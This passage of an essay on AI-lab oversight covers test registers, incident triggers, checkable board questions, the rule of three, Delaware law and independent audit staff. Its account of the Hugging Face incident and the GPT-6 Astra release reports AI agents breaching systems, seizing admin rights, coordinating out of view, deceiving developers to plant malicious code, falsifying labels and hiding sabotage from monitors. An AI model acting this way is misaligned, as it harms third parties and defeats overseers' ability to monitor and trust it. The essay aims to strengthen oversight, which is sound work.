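When *p* is 20 per cent, a run the company says nothing about has a 22 per cent chance of being unsafe if the company tests a tenth of its runs, and a 71 per cent chance if it tests nine tenths. If the company tests every run, any run it says nothing about has certainly failed.

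Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that when buyers know a seller has information and could prove it, they take silence as a bad sign, so sellers with better news disclose it until only those with the worst news stay silent. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this can fail when buyers aren't sure the seller has any information, because a seller with bad news can then pass for one with no news. In the same way, a company that has failed a test can pass for one that hasn't run it.

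A register of tests stops the company from hiding failed tests among runs it never tested. Suppose the company must list every test when it begins and mark it as completed when it ends, but still doesn't have to report the result. The overseer can now divide the 60 runs with no reported result into two groups. The 50 with no test on the register still have a 20 per cent chance each of being unsafe. For the 10 with a completed test, the chance is 100 per cent, so the overseer can identify every failed test without seeing the results.

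Real tests can be wrong, and companies sometimes have good reasons to keep a good result quiet. If management withheld 10 of the 40 passes for security reasons, along with the 10 failures, silence about a completed test would mean a 50 per cent chance that the run was unsafe. An overseer shouldn't reject a model on that basis, but would have good reason to ask for the result.

This arithmetic doesn't help when management doesn't know the answer either. If the leaders of OpenAI's incident response told the safety committee nothing about a message board on 5 July, the committee could have inferred nothing from their silence, because the leaders didn't know what there was to report.

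### Registers, triggers and retained records

A test register works best against withholding and selective framing. Medicine adopted the idea because drug companies could publish their successful trials and leave out the rest. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before they enrol the first patient. In the imaginary company, a register would show the committee two network tests but only one result, a gap any director could notice.

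The register needs to cover informal tests as well as official ones, or the engineer's attempt with better tools will never appear on it. Ideally, the software that launches an evaluation would add it to the register automatically. Management could still keep worrying results off the register by testing less, so the overseer also has to insist on a minimum set of tests for each model.

An incident trigger is a rule that requires a lab to report certain events to its overseer within a fixed time. It addresses delays and news that gets lost between teams. The trigger should be an event staff can observe, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, whether or not they think it is important. A trigger like that would have required OpenAI's staff to report what they saw in late May, even without understanding what it meant. A second rule, covering any agent that gains administrator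 rights it was not given, would have triggered another report on 5 July, before the evaluations resumed.

The committee might have read both reports and done nothing. It might also get too many reports. OpenAI reported 80-odd cases to California, and even if they all fell within six months, that would be only three or four a week, which a committee with some help could read. But a trigger that caught every minor breach of permissions could produce thousands, and the committee would stop reading them.

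Keeping records lets a company find out later what it missed at the time. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it still had the records of the run. When it took the crashed service offline on 5 July, it kept a copy of the contents, so rebuilding the service cleared the agents' message board without destroying the evidence. The letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office, signed by 15 attorneys general, asked OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of material, including anything about earlier intrusions and any staff complaints or recommendations about safeguards for testing. The attorneys general sent it almost two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. A standing retention rule would have applied from the start.

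Overseers also need a right of access to the underlying records or the people who made them, and not just to management's account. OpenAI's dispute with California illustrates the difference. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it did not stonewall the attorney general's office but briefed it several times. Those briefings may well have left out the details the state wanted, because the company chooses what to put in them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (NPR, 2026) reports the state's claim that the figure of more than 80 is higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. OpenAI also said it had identified no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, and the state responded by pointing to the Australian breach.

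### Good reasons for secrecy

Some information about AI models is dangerous to publish. A description of a software flaw can help criminals until somebody fixes the flaw, and a detailed record of how a model helped with a biological weapon would help anyone who wanted to build one. Publishing a test can also spoil it. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had read the public paper and code for their own evaluation, and used them to work out how the grader might judge their answers. Companies also have to protect personal data, trade secrets and information that other firms have shared in confidence.

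Overseers sometimes want secrecy too. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without mutual agreement. His agency was still checking its logs, which gave him a reason to ask. But the portal had been offline for three days, and staff in the minister's office were also worried about the news coverage.

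Most of these are reasons to withhold information from the public, not from a director or regulator who is bound to keep it confidential. When management says something is too sensitive to share, the overseer can ask who would be harmed by the disclosure and when the information will stop being sensitive. A flaw in someone else's software stops being sensitive soon after it is repaired. Instructions for making a weapon may always be sensitive, but a committee can learn that a model produced them without seeing them.

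Legal privilege is harder to deal with, because it can let a company withhold information from the overseer in particular. Companies often hire investigators through their lawyers, which may let them keep the findings out of court. OpenAI's technical report, for example, describes the security firm CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". Companies have a fair claim to private legal advice, especially when an attorney general is preparing to sue. But a safety committee is on the company's side of that lawsuit, so it has a much stronger case than the attorney general for seeing the findings. It can arrange with the lawyers to see them without giving up the privilege.

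## Questions a nontechnical overseer can ask and check

An overseer who has a test register or an incident report still has to ask about it and tell a good answer from a poor one. Churchill asked many of his questions in short written notes called minutes, and he sent many of these to the military through General Hastings Ismay, his chief staff officer. In July 1940 he announced that he would give his directions in writing, or confirm them in writing straight afterwards, and that he took no responsibility for supposed decisions that nobody had recorded. He discusses the habit in his memoir *Their Finest Hour*, under the heading "The Written Word".

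### How Churchill's minutes worked

*Military Commanders Part 2* (Cohen, 2016) prints Churchill's minute of 30 March 1941, which began the argument over the VICTOR exercise. Churchill first restated the planners' assumptions, which gave them a chance to correct him. He then wrote that he presumed the staff had worked out the details, and added "Let me see them." Most of the questions that followed asked for a number, so a vague reply would have been obvious.

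Churchill thought it reasonable to rehearse for a very strong invasion, but said it would be "a darkening counsel" to base serious military thought on the same gloomy assumptions. He was asking whether the figures were right and what the staff meant to use them for.

The *CAB 195/1 transcript*, notes of a War Cabinet meeting, gives another example. The air force had sent nine bombers, with 250 fighters, as bait for German aircraft. It lost 15 aircraft and 11 pilots, and was sure of destroying only four German ones. Churchill said that fighter operations over France should stop if they showed no profit, and that the cabinet should review them in a week. He said this rather than writing it, and "profit" could have been more precise, but everyone left the meeting knowing the test for continuing the operations and when it would be applied.

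Sometimes overseers could check a forecast against later events. In September 1944 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee suggested that Germany would collapse by December. Churchill disagreed, and by the new year anyone could see that he had been right.

Churchill used his minutes to give orders as well as to ask questions. In a minute dated 19 March 1944, he reviewed his differences with the Chiefs of Staff over the war against Japan and then gave them his rulings, according to the catalogue summary by the Churchill Archives Centre (1944).

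The commanders often complained that Churchill watched military detail too closely. In June 1941 Dill warned General Claude Auchinleck, the incoming commander in the Middle East, to expect "great and often undue pressure" from the government. Brooke wrote in his diary in September 1944 that Churchill knew no details and had only half the picture. *Alanbrooke and Churchill* (Templewood, 1957), a review of a book based on the diary, notes that Brooke did not originally mean it for publication. The generals had a point about the pressure, but Cohen adds that Churchill was reading decrypted German messages, which makes his impatience with Auchinleck easier to understand. An overseer who has a reason for asking a question should usually give it.

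### What makes a question checkable

A checkable question is one whose answer a layperson can test against a record, a later outcome or a second expert. "Is the model safe?" isn't checkable, because a director has nothing to compare the answer with. These are:

- "How many times did you run the network test, and what did you get each time?" The director can compare the answer with the test register.
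- "How many serious incidents do you expect in the first three months?" The director can compare the answer with the incident log three months later.
- "Is it realistic to give the model better tools?" The director can put the same question to an outside tester.

The director should get the engineer's answer in writing before checking it. Otherwise the two may honestly remember it differently.

A request for reassurance can sound like a question whose answer can be checked. If a director asks whether the team is comfortable with a release, the team will say yes, because it proposed the release. The director learns nothing from this, since the team would have given the same answer if the tests had gone badly.

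A compliance checklist shows whether staff completed a step, but not what they found. The imaginary company from the earlier sections could truthfully tick "network test completed" whether the model had broken in 4 per cent of the time or 18 per cent.

Churchill questioned his generals to get them to say more, and he changed his mind if the answer was good. Some of Cohen's admirers call this cross-examination, which is a closer comparison. But a barrister cross-examines a hostile witness to make a point to a judge, often with questions the barrister can already answer, and a sensible witness says as little as possible.

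### Six questions

A director could put these questions to management before any of its main decisions about a model, from starting a training run to releasing it:

1. What must be true for this plan to be safe? The answer should be a short list of claims, each of which could turn out to be false. The director can then ask for the evidence behind each and spend most of the meeting on the weakest.
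2. What result would change your mind? Management should name the result before anyone runs the test. If no result would delay the release, the test isn't informing the decision.
3. What did you predict last time? Over a year or two, the answers show whose judgment to trust, which is otherwise very hard for a layperson to tell.
4. Which option was rejected? Somebody probably suggested waiting a month or releasing to fewer customers. If management can't name an alternative, it may not have considered one.
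5. Who disagrees, and may I hear them? If the answer is "nobody", the director can ask whom management consulted.
6. What was not tested? Staff usually know, and they may be relieved that somebody asked.

Cohen's view of the Iraq war illustrates the last question. In 2003, according to the Claremont Review of Books, he judged that the planning had followed his model and that Rumsfeld had "won his war". Two years later he admitted he had not imagined that the civilian and military leaders would treat the period after the fighting as secondary, writing, "I did not know, but I might have guessed."

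*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) turns the second question into a procedure. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. The paper's example is a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then sets thresholds in pairs, so that if the model scores above a certain level on a dangerous task, its safeguards must reach a certain level of effectiveness.

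A lawyer on a safety committee could write these thresholds down before the test and compare them with the result, even without being able to work them out. The lawyer could also ask what the risk tolerance is. When Campos and colleagues wrote their paper, no AI developer had explicitly set the kind of risk tolerance they describe.

### What a clean test record proves

Management will often reply that a test found no failures. Suppose that staff ran 100 trials and the model behaved properly every time. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

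(1 − *p*)^100.

A model that fails 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance (0.97^100) of passing 100 trials without a failure. Statisticians commonly accept a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and by that standard 100 clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3 per cent.

The same calculation works for any number of trials, *n*. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

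*p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

which is called the rule of three. If customers then use the model a million times, a rate of 3 per cent means 30,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but 100 trials can't rule out 30,000. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million uses, staff would need three million clean trials.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the test catches every failure. If the test catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles. For very rare disasters, nobody can run enough trials. Campos and colleagues cite the American aviation standard of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that with this rule would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. Aviation engineers instead model the sequences of smaller failures that could lead to a crash and estimate how likely each sequence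 is.

Whenever management reports no failures, a director can ask how many trials there were, divide three by that number, and multiply the result by the number of times people will use the model.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, OpenAI gave the model its first Critical rating for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

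Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning, which engineers call its chain of thought, to tell what the model is really doing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a substantial drop in monitorability, which is how well such monitors can do this.

OpenAI therefore released a model that was better at breaking into computers and harder to monitor. The company's published documents answer some of the six questions well.

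| Question | What OpenAI published | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true? | Astra is well aligned, safeguards stop attackers, and monitoring adds a second layer of protection | Mostly |
| What would change your mind? | Numerical thresholds for biology, but an unspecified "limit" for monitorability | Partly |
| What did you predict last time? | An August warning about the Critical rating, but no review of earlier expectations about monitorability | Partly |
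| Which option was rejected? | The delays and restrictions it chose, but no comparison with a later or narrower release | No |
| Who disagrees? | Findings and reservations from outside testers, but nothing about dissent among staff | Partly |
| What was not tested? | Many specific gaps, from OpenAI and from the testers | Yes |

The safety committee may have received fuller answers in private. A director who did not receive them could ask about the gaps in this table at the next meeting.

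OpenAI said its main reason for releasing Astra, a model that was harder to monitor, was that Astra is well aligned, meaning that it does what its developers and users intend. In its largest test, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its own staff's past coding work and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each complete the last step. A monitor then looked for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling monitoring systems or uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times.

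But OpenAI identified misbehaviour in this test by judging the chain of thought, and in other tests Astra's chains of thought were often shorter and left out evidence that a monitor needs. How many of the 39 missing flags are due to better behaviour, and how many to the monitor having less to read? OpenAI has not published a breakdown. Better behaviour probably explains much of the difference, since Astra also did better in a test that counted attacks on honeypots, which are planted targets the model had no permission to touch. Sol attacked them in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra never did.

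A director who read only OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary published on release day, would also have missed how often the models suspected they were being tested. In 9.6 per cent of the coding test's tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in an evaluation, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. The system card reports these figures and shows that Astra kept its advantage when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's warnings that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability.

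OpenAI set a more precise threshold for biology than for monitorability. On one virology test, the threshold was 31 per cent, based on human experts' scores. Astra scored about 56 per cent, and OpenAI applied its safeguards for High biological capability. On monitorability, OpenAI wrote only that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. A director could ask OpenAI to state that limit as a number before it trains the next model, while nobody knows whether the model will cross it.

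OpenAI's predictions have a mixed record. In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it paused many Astra workloads until they met stricter security requirements. The September rating justified this caution. Its earlier research on monitoring proved too reassuring. OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and presented this as good news for monitorability. But Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, in 60.9 per cent of cases of moderate length, compared with 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. However, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

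The outside testers disagreed with OpenAI more than readers of the summary would guess. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra hard hacking challenges in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside software projects that were not part of the challenge. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did this in 2 of 500 runs. A director might ask which set of instructions is closer to what customers will write. AISI cautioned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so these runs may not show what it would do to real targets.

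In some of the simulated attacks, Astra invented identities to deceive a project's developers and made honest contributions to win their trust before trying to slip in malicious code. It asked the user for permission 81 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The system card includes no figures for Sol on this test. A director could ask for them, since OpenAI's case for the release depends partly on Astra respecting limits better than Sol does.

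Other critics objected to Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts who feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The director would next ask what comparison made OpenAI so confident.

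The system card is most useful for showing what was not tested. AISI could not complete its tests of whether Astra evades monitors while working as an agent. Apollo Research, another outside group, had three days for its tests and access to Astra's chain of thought on only two of them. OpenAI's tests of communication between agents did not measure how often agents working for the same user contact one another, though the company had noticed them doing so internally. A director should probably ask about this gap in the communication tests first, given the message boards that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

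The card's data-labelling results show how the rule of three works in practice. Apollo tested Astra on a data-labelling task, and Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm false data would do. The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.015 per cent, or 150 failures in a million uses. But without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 1,700 in a million, so we can learn little from the clean record about users who don't explain the harm.

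The other is the coding test, where the monitor never gave its highest rating, which is for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. With 54,218 tasks, the upper limit on the rate of such misbehaviour is about 55 in a million if the monitor misses nothing. But when OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a software benchmark and hide it, the first layer of its monitoring system caught only 2.1 per cent of cases. If the monitor were equally poor at detecting a broader plan, the limit would rise to about 2,600 in a million. That is close to a worst case, because Astra was hiding its conduct on request, and a monitor with access to both reasoning and actions caught every honeypot attack. A director should ask how well the monitor detects the particular behaviour it did not find.

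### Whether structured questions lead to better decisions

The best-known technique of this kind is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in the Harvard Business Review in 2007. A team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. In a 1989 study, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington counted and classified the reasons people gave for events, but did not test whether the reasons were correct. Klein nevertheless cited the study as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for it.

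Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem more directly in 2010. They asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic, using either a premortem or one of several alternatives, such as listing pros and cons. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan the most. Reducing confidence is useful if people are overconfident, as planners often are, but the experiment didn't show that the plan deserved less confidence or that anyone made a better one afterward.

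Asking what would change someone's mind has better support. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies with opposite findings. Students usually judge the study they agree with to be better, and telling them to be fair and unbiased made little difference. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers asked them whether they would have judged the same study as favourably if it had come out the other way. A director could similarly ask an engineer whether management would have called the test with better tools unrealistic if the model had done well.

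Intelligence agencies have gone furthest in teaching structured methods, with disappointing results. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each one against every piece of evidence, and tries to rule explanations out. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested it on 50 intelligence analysts, about half of whom had just learned the method. The analysts who used it were slightly less accurate than those who used no particular method. However, the researchers reduced the average error by 61 per cent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaging them across analysts.

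So structured questions can make people less confident and less one-sided, but the evidence that they make people more accurate is weak. None of these studies involved a board questioning a company that knew more than it did. The experiments also gave everyone the same information, whereas an overseer's question may bring out a figure that management left out, which could be more useful than any improvement in reasoning. The intelligence study suggests an easy addition to the protocol. A director could ask five engineers separately for the probability of a serious incident and take the average. The director would also learn who disagrees, for example if one engineer says 1 per cent and another says 20.

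### What Delaware law expects directors to ask

OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors have a legal reason to ask about safety, because both companies are incorporated in Delaware. Directors of Delaware companies must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious legal and safety risks, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. This is called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Stockholders who sue under it usually lose, because they have to show bad faith and not just poor judgment.

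In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one of these lawsuits go ahead. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring management to report on it. Managers had received bad test results that never appeared in the board's minutes. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court held that this wasn't enough when food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream.

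A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that, after the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The judge let the case against the directors proceed, and insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. Both courts ruled before any trial, deciding only that the allegations, if true, would be enough to show that the directors had broken the law.

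No Delaware court seems to have applied these cases to an AI developer. Containing dangerous models looks at least as critical to OpenAI as controlling listeria was to Blue Bell, and after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI's directors could hardly claim they had no warning. But the duty is fairly easy to satisfy. OpenAI already has a safety committee, and a board that meets regularly, receives reports and asks a few undemanding questions is probably safe from liability. The law also mainly protects the company and its stockholders, so a director who wants to protect everyone else will have to ask for more than Delaware requires.

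These cases give directors a reason to keep a written record. The stockholders in both used board documents to show how little the directors had discussed safety. Dated questions and answers would help prove that a board had tried to oversee safety, although they would also show what it knew.

### Ritual, rehearsal and engineers' time

A director who asks questions mainly to create a record may stop listening to the answers. Surgical teams may have done something similar with checklists. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals around the world introduced a short checklist. Ontario then got its hospitals to adopt one, and nearly all reported using it. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared death rates at 101 of those hospitals before and after adoption and found no significant fall (0.71 to 0.65 per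 cent). Perhaps many teams filled in the checklist without paying attention to it. It is also possible that the Ontario hospitals were already so good that there was little left to improve, or that the first study, which had no control group, had overstated the benefit.

A board can keep its questions from becoming a formality by checking at least one answer from each meeting against the records and dropping any question whose answers have not surprised it for a year. It can also begin each meeting by reviewing the answers from the last one so that it can ask harder follow-up questions, as Churchill did in his second letter about VICTOR after reading the reply to his first.

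Management can also rehearse a polished answer if it knows that the committee always asks what was not tested. Some of this is welcome, because the easiest way to prepare is to run the missing test, but staff may also learn to sound candid without being candid. OpenAI faces a similar problem when it trains models to resist attacks, since a model may learn to resist only the attacks it has seen. In one set of its tests, half the prompts therefore came from an attacking program that it had not used in training. Directors can likewise keep some questions back, pick a test from the register at random, or have an AI system suggest questions that management has not heard before.

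The objection about engineers' time is harder to dismiss, since the people who can answer are often the ones fixing the problem. If each of the six questions takes two engineers a day, every major decision requires 12 days of engineers' work, and follow-up questions could easily double that. This is reasonable for a release like Astra's, but not for every minor update. A staff working for the overseer, as statisticians did for Churchill, could find some of the answers without the engineers' help.

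Asking for reports less often may not save time, though. Early in the Second World War, the Chiefs of Staff began sending one of their reports to ministers monthly instead of weekly, partly to spare their staffs. Ironside, then the head of the army, found that the monthly report took more work than the weekly one had, and proposed returning to weekly reports.

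## Technical staff who report to the overseer

Churchill had a small statistical staff to help him with his generals' figures. He set it up in the autumn of 1939, when he ran the Admiralty, and took it with him to Downing Street the next year. Its head was Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and old friend. A safety committee could likewise hire a few people to read test records, redo calculations and tell its members which answers to doubt.

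### Four tests of independence

How independent these staff are depends on who hires, pays and can dismiss them, and on who receives their report first. Suppose an analyst at the imaginary company finds that the model broke into the test network in 18 per cent of attempts rather than 4 per cent. If management gets the report first, it can ask for softer wording or another month of checks. Management can still object when the report goes to the committee first, but the committee will already have the figure.

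| | Who hires | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who gets the report first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | Management | The company | Management | Management |
| Consultant engaged by management | Management | The company | Management | Usually management |
| Expert director | Whoever appoints the board | Usually the company | Whoever can remove directors | No report; a director votes |
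| Overseer's own staff | The overseer | The overseer, from a protected budget | The overseer | The overseer |

Management can reorganise a company's safety team at will, however good its work is. In July 2026, OpenAI was replacing its head of safety with an executive in charge of both research and safety, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). The Financial Times reported that the company had also disbanded its preparedness team that month. But OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

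Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, two of whom had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the employees said they were being punished for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but in either case a committee that relied on these employees to explain the attack would have lost them because management had the authority to dismiss them.

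A consultant's independence depends on who hires them. OpenAI commissioned METR and Redwood Research to study the attack and chose the seven days they would examine. The embedded evaluators described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* do not work for the safety committee either.

Expert directors such as Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano can follow the evidence, but they have other jobs and can't spend three weeks reading logs. They also vote on decisions that someone else should check. But they would be good at choosing the technical staff, which a lawyer might struggle to do.

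### Churchill's Statistical Section

The Statistical Section had about 20 people, mostly economists and the clerks who did their calculations and drew their charts. They collected figures from the ministries, looked for discrepancies, and reduced the results to a page or a chart for Churchill. Lindemann chose the staff, answered only to Churchill, and sent him a note roughly once a day. The ministries resented this.

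Its best-known check concerned the bombing of Germany. Crews reported that they had attacked their targets, and the air force believed them. In 1941 Lindemann had his assistant David Bensusan-Butt compare those reports with more than 600 night photographs the bombers had taken in June and July. Only one in three of the aircraft reported to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Over the industrial Ruhr, it was one in ten. Air force commanders objected that the weather had been bad and the photographs might not be typical, but Churchill told the head of the air force that the paper needed his urgent attention.

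Bensusan-Butt was a civil servant, not an airman. He needed the photographs, the crews' reports and time to compare them. An analyst could compare an AI company's slides with its test records in much the same way.

Seven months later Lindemann gave Churchill a much worse calculation. In March 1942 he argued that bombing could make about a third of the German population homeless by the middle of 1943. The steps were simple:

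1. Britain would build about 10,000 bombers in that time, and each would drop about 40 tons of bombs before it was lost, or 400,000 tons in all.
2. Half of that, 200,000 tons, would land on the built-up areas of 58 large towns.
3. Each ton would make 100 to 200 people homeless, judging by German raids on British cities. That gives 20 to 40 million people, and the 58 towns had about 22 million.

The second step was hard to reconcile with Bensusan-Butt's photographs, which showed that only about one in five of all the bombers sent out had come within five miles of the target. If one ton in five hit the towns, the total falls to between 8 and 16 million. Lindemann had some reason to expect better accuracy, because the air force was just introducing a radio navigation aid, but he assumed a large improvement that nobody had yet seen.

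Two other scientists told him the estimate was too high. Henry Tizard thought it was five times too high, and Patrick Blackett thought six. According to C. P. Snow's *Science and Government* (1961), the postwar survey of bomb damage showed that it had been ten times too high. Lindemann also claimed that losing their homes would break people's morale, although the researchers who had studied the British cities found no such breakdown. His paper did not create the policy, since the air force had already received orders in February to bomb cities. But Churchill relied on Lindemann to catch bad numbers, and the paper gave him a numerical argument for continuing the bombing.

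### McNamara's Office of Systems Analysis

Robert McNamara came to the Pentagon from the Ford Motor Company in 1961 and found that the army, navy and air force each prepared its own plans and budget. He could cut them but had no good way to compare them. He hired civilian analysts, many of them economists, to work under Alain Enthoven. Their office drafted memoranda on subjects such as nuclear missiles, the services commented on the drafts, and McNamara decided. This reversed the usual order, since the secretary's staff now wrote the first version and the services had to explain what was wrong with it.

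Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith describe the office's work in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). Military planners believed that the Soviet Union had 175 divisions, far too many for NATO to stop without nuclear weapons. The analysts pointed out that the US Army had about a million soldiers and only 16 divisions, so it was hard to see how a Soviet army of about two million could have 175. They found that many Soviet divisions existed largely on paper, and that even the full ones were much smaller than American divisions. A director could have asked about the discrepancy without a staff, but would have needed one to explain it.

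The same office did little to correct the strategy in Vietnam. Enthoven and Smith write that it had hardly any part in planning it. By 1967, two years into the war, its analysts had found that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore limit its own losses, which undermined the plan to win by attrition. McNamara had people who could test Westmoreland's assumptions, but he had mostly set them to work on budgets.

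The office also depended on his support. Melvin Laird, who became defence secretary in 1969, gave much of the initiative in planning forces back to the services, and the analysts returned to commenting on other people's drafts.

### The Pentagon's operational test office

Congress gave another group of Pentagon experts firmer protection in 1983, when it created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Legislators did so because they suspected that the services were too lenient when testing weapons they wanted to buy. The president appoints the director, and the Senate must confirm the choice. By law, the director reports to the defence secretary without needing anyone else's approval, may see any department records the job requires, and sends an annual report to both the secretary and Congress.

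The Pentagon may not put a major weapon into full production until the director has told Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic combat conditions, though the director can't veto it. In 1985, after poor results in such tests, Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, on which the army had spent about $1.8 billion. A similar rule for AI would forbid a release until the overseer's own staff had reported on the tests, and would leave the decision to the overseer.

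In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its use of contractors. He said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may well have been redundant, but the remaining staff had to cover the same weapons. Hegseth also ran the department whose weapons they were testing. The law still guaranteed that their report would reach Congress, without guaranteeing the office enough staff to write a good one.

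### Internal audit for AI developers

The nearest equivalent in an ordinary company is internal audit, a team that examines whether the company's controls work and reports to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposed that AI companies set one up. At the time, none of the leading developers seemed to have one.

Under his proposal, the engineers remain responsible for the risks of their work, a safety or compliance team helps and challenges them, and the auditors are separate from both groups. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief auditor reports on how reliable that assessment is. At the imaginary company, the risk officer might report the 4 per cent, and the auditor would add that staff had run a second test and not reported it.

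Schuett suggests that auditors examine how staff choose which evaluations to run, sit in when staff discuss worrying results, and try to predict later results from earlier ones. If their predictions are poor, the board should put less weight on the evaluations.

Two years later, in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examined what to audit, what auditors may see, who should do the audits, and how often.

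Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it, or the way people make decisions about it. Findings about the model are the most direct but go out of date fastest, because attackers keep inventing ways around safeguards. Audits of decision-making are cheap and their findings stay valid longer, but they can miss technical failures. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, yet thieves got in through a known flaw it had not fixed. An audit of the surrounding systems would probably have helped OpenAI most in 2026, because auditors could have noticed that its reasoning monitors were not running during the cyber evaluations.

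Auditors' access limits what they can conclude. They can use policies and organisation charts to confirm that a rule exists, but they need interviews and incident records to find out whether anyone follows it, and logs or the model itself to test the technical controls. Since a leak of the model's weights could be disastrous, Gomez and colleagues suggest graded permissions, secure rooms and time limits for the most sensitive material.

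They favour a permanent chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company has to share more secrets with it. Employees who move from a safety team know the systems well, but should wait before auditing controls they helped design.

Annual audits are normal in other industries, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss roughly two releases in three. They also describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, which might just fit between releases.

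Auditors can make hiding a result risky without checking every test. In the worked example of Feaver's model, a detection chance above 20 per cent was enough to deter management. If the test register lists 40 tests and management has misreported one, auditors who check 10 at random against the original records have a 25 per cent chance of finding it. At two days each, the 10 checks would take one person about a month. This example assumes that the auditors recognise the problem and that the board then acts.

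Neither paper reports a trial at an AI developer, and Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow things down, that management finds informal ways to influence them, and that few people know both auditing and AI. The White House Accord of September 2026 moves companies in this direction. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each signatory is expected to empower a team to check its safety controls and to have an independent board committee receive reports from that team and an outside auditor. If management can still dismiss the team's head, the team will be a second safety team rather than internal audit.

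### The staffing gap at OpenAI

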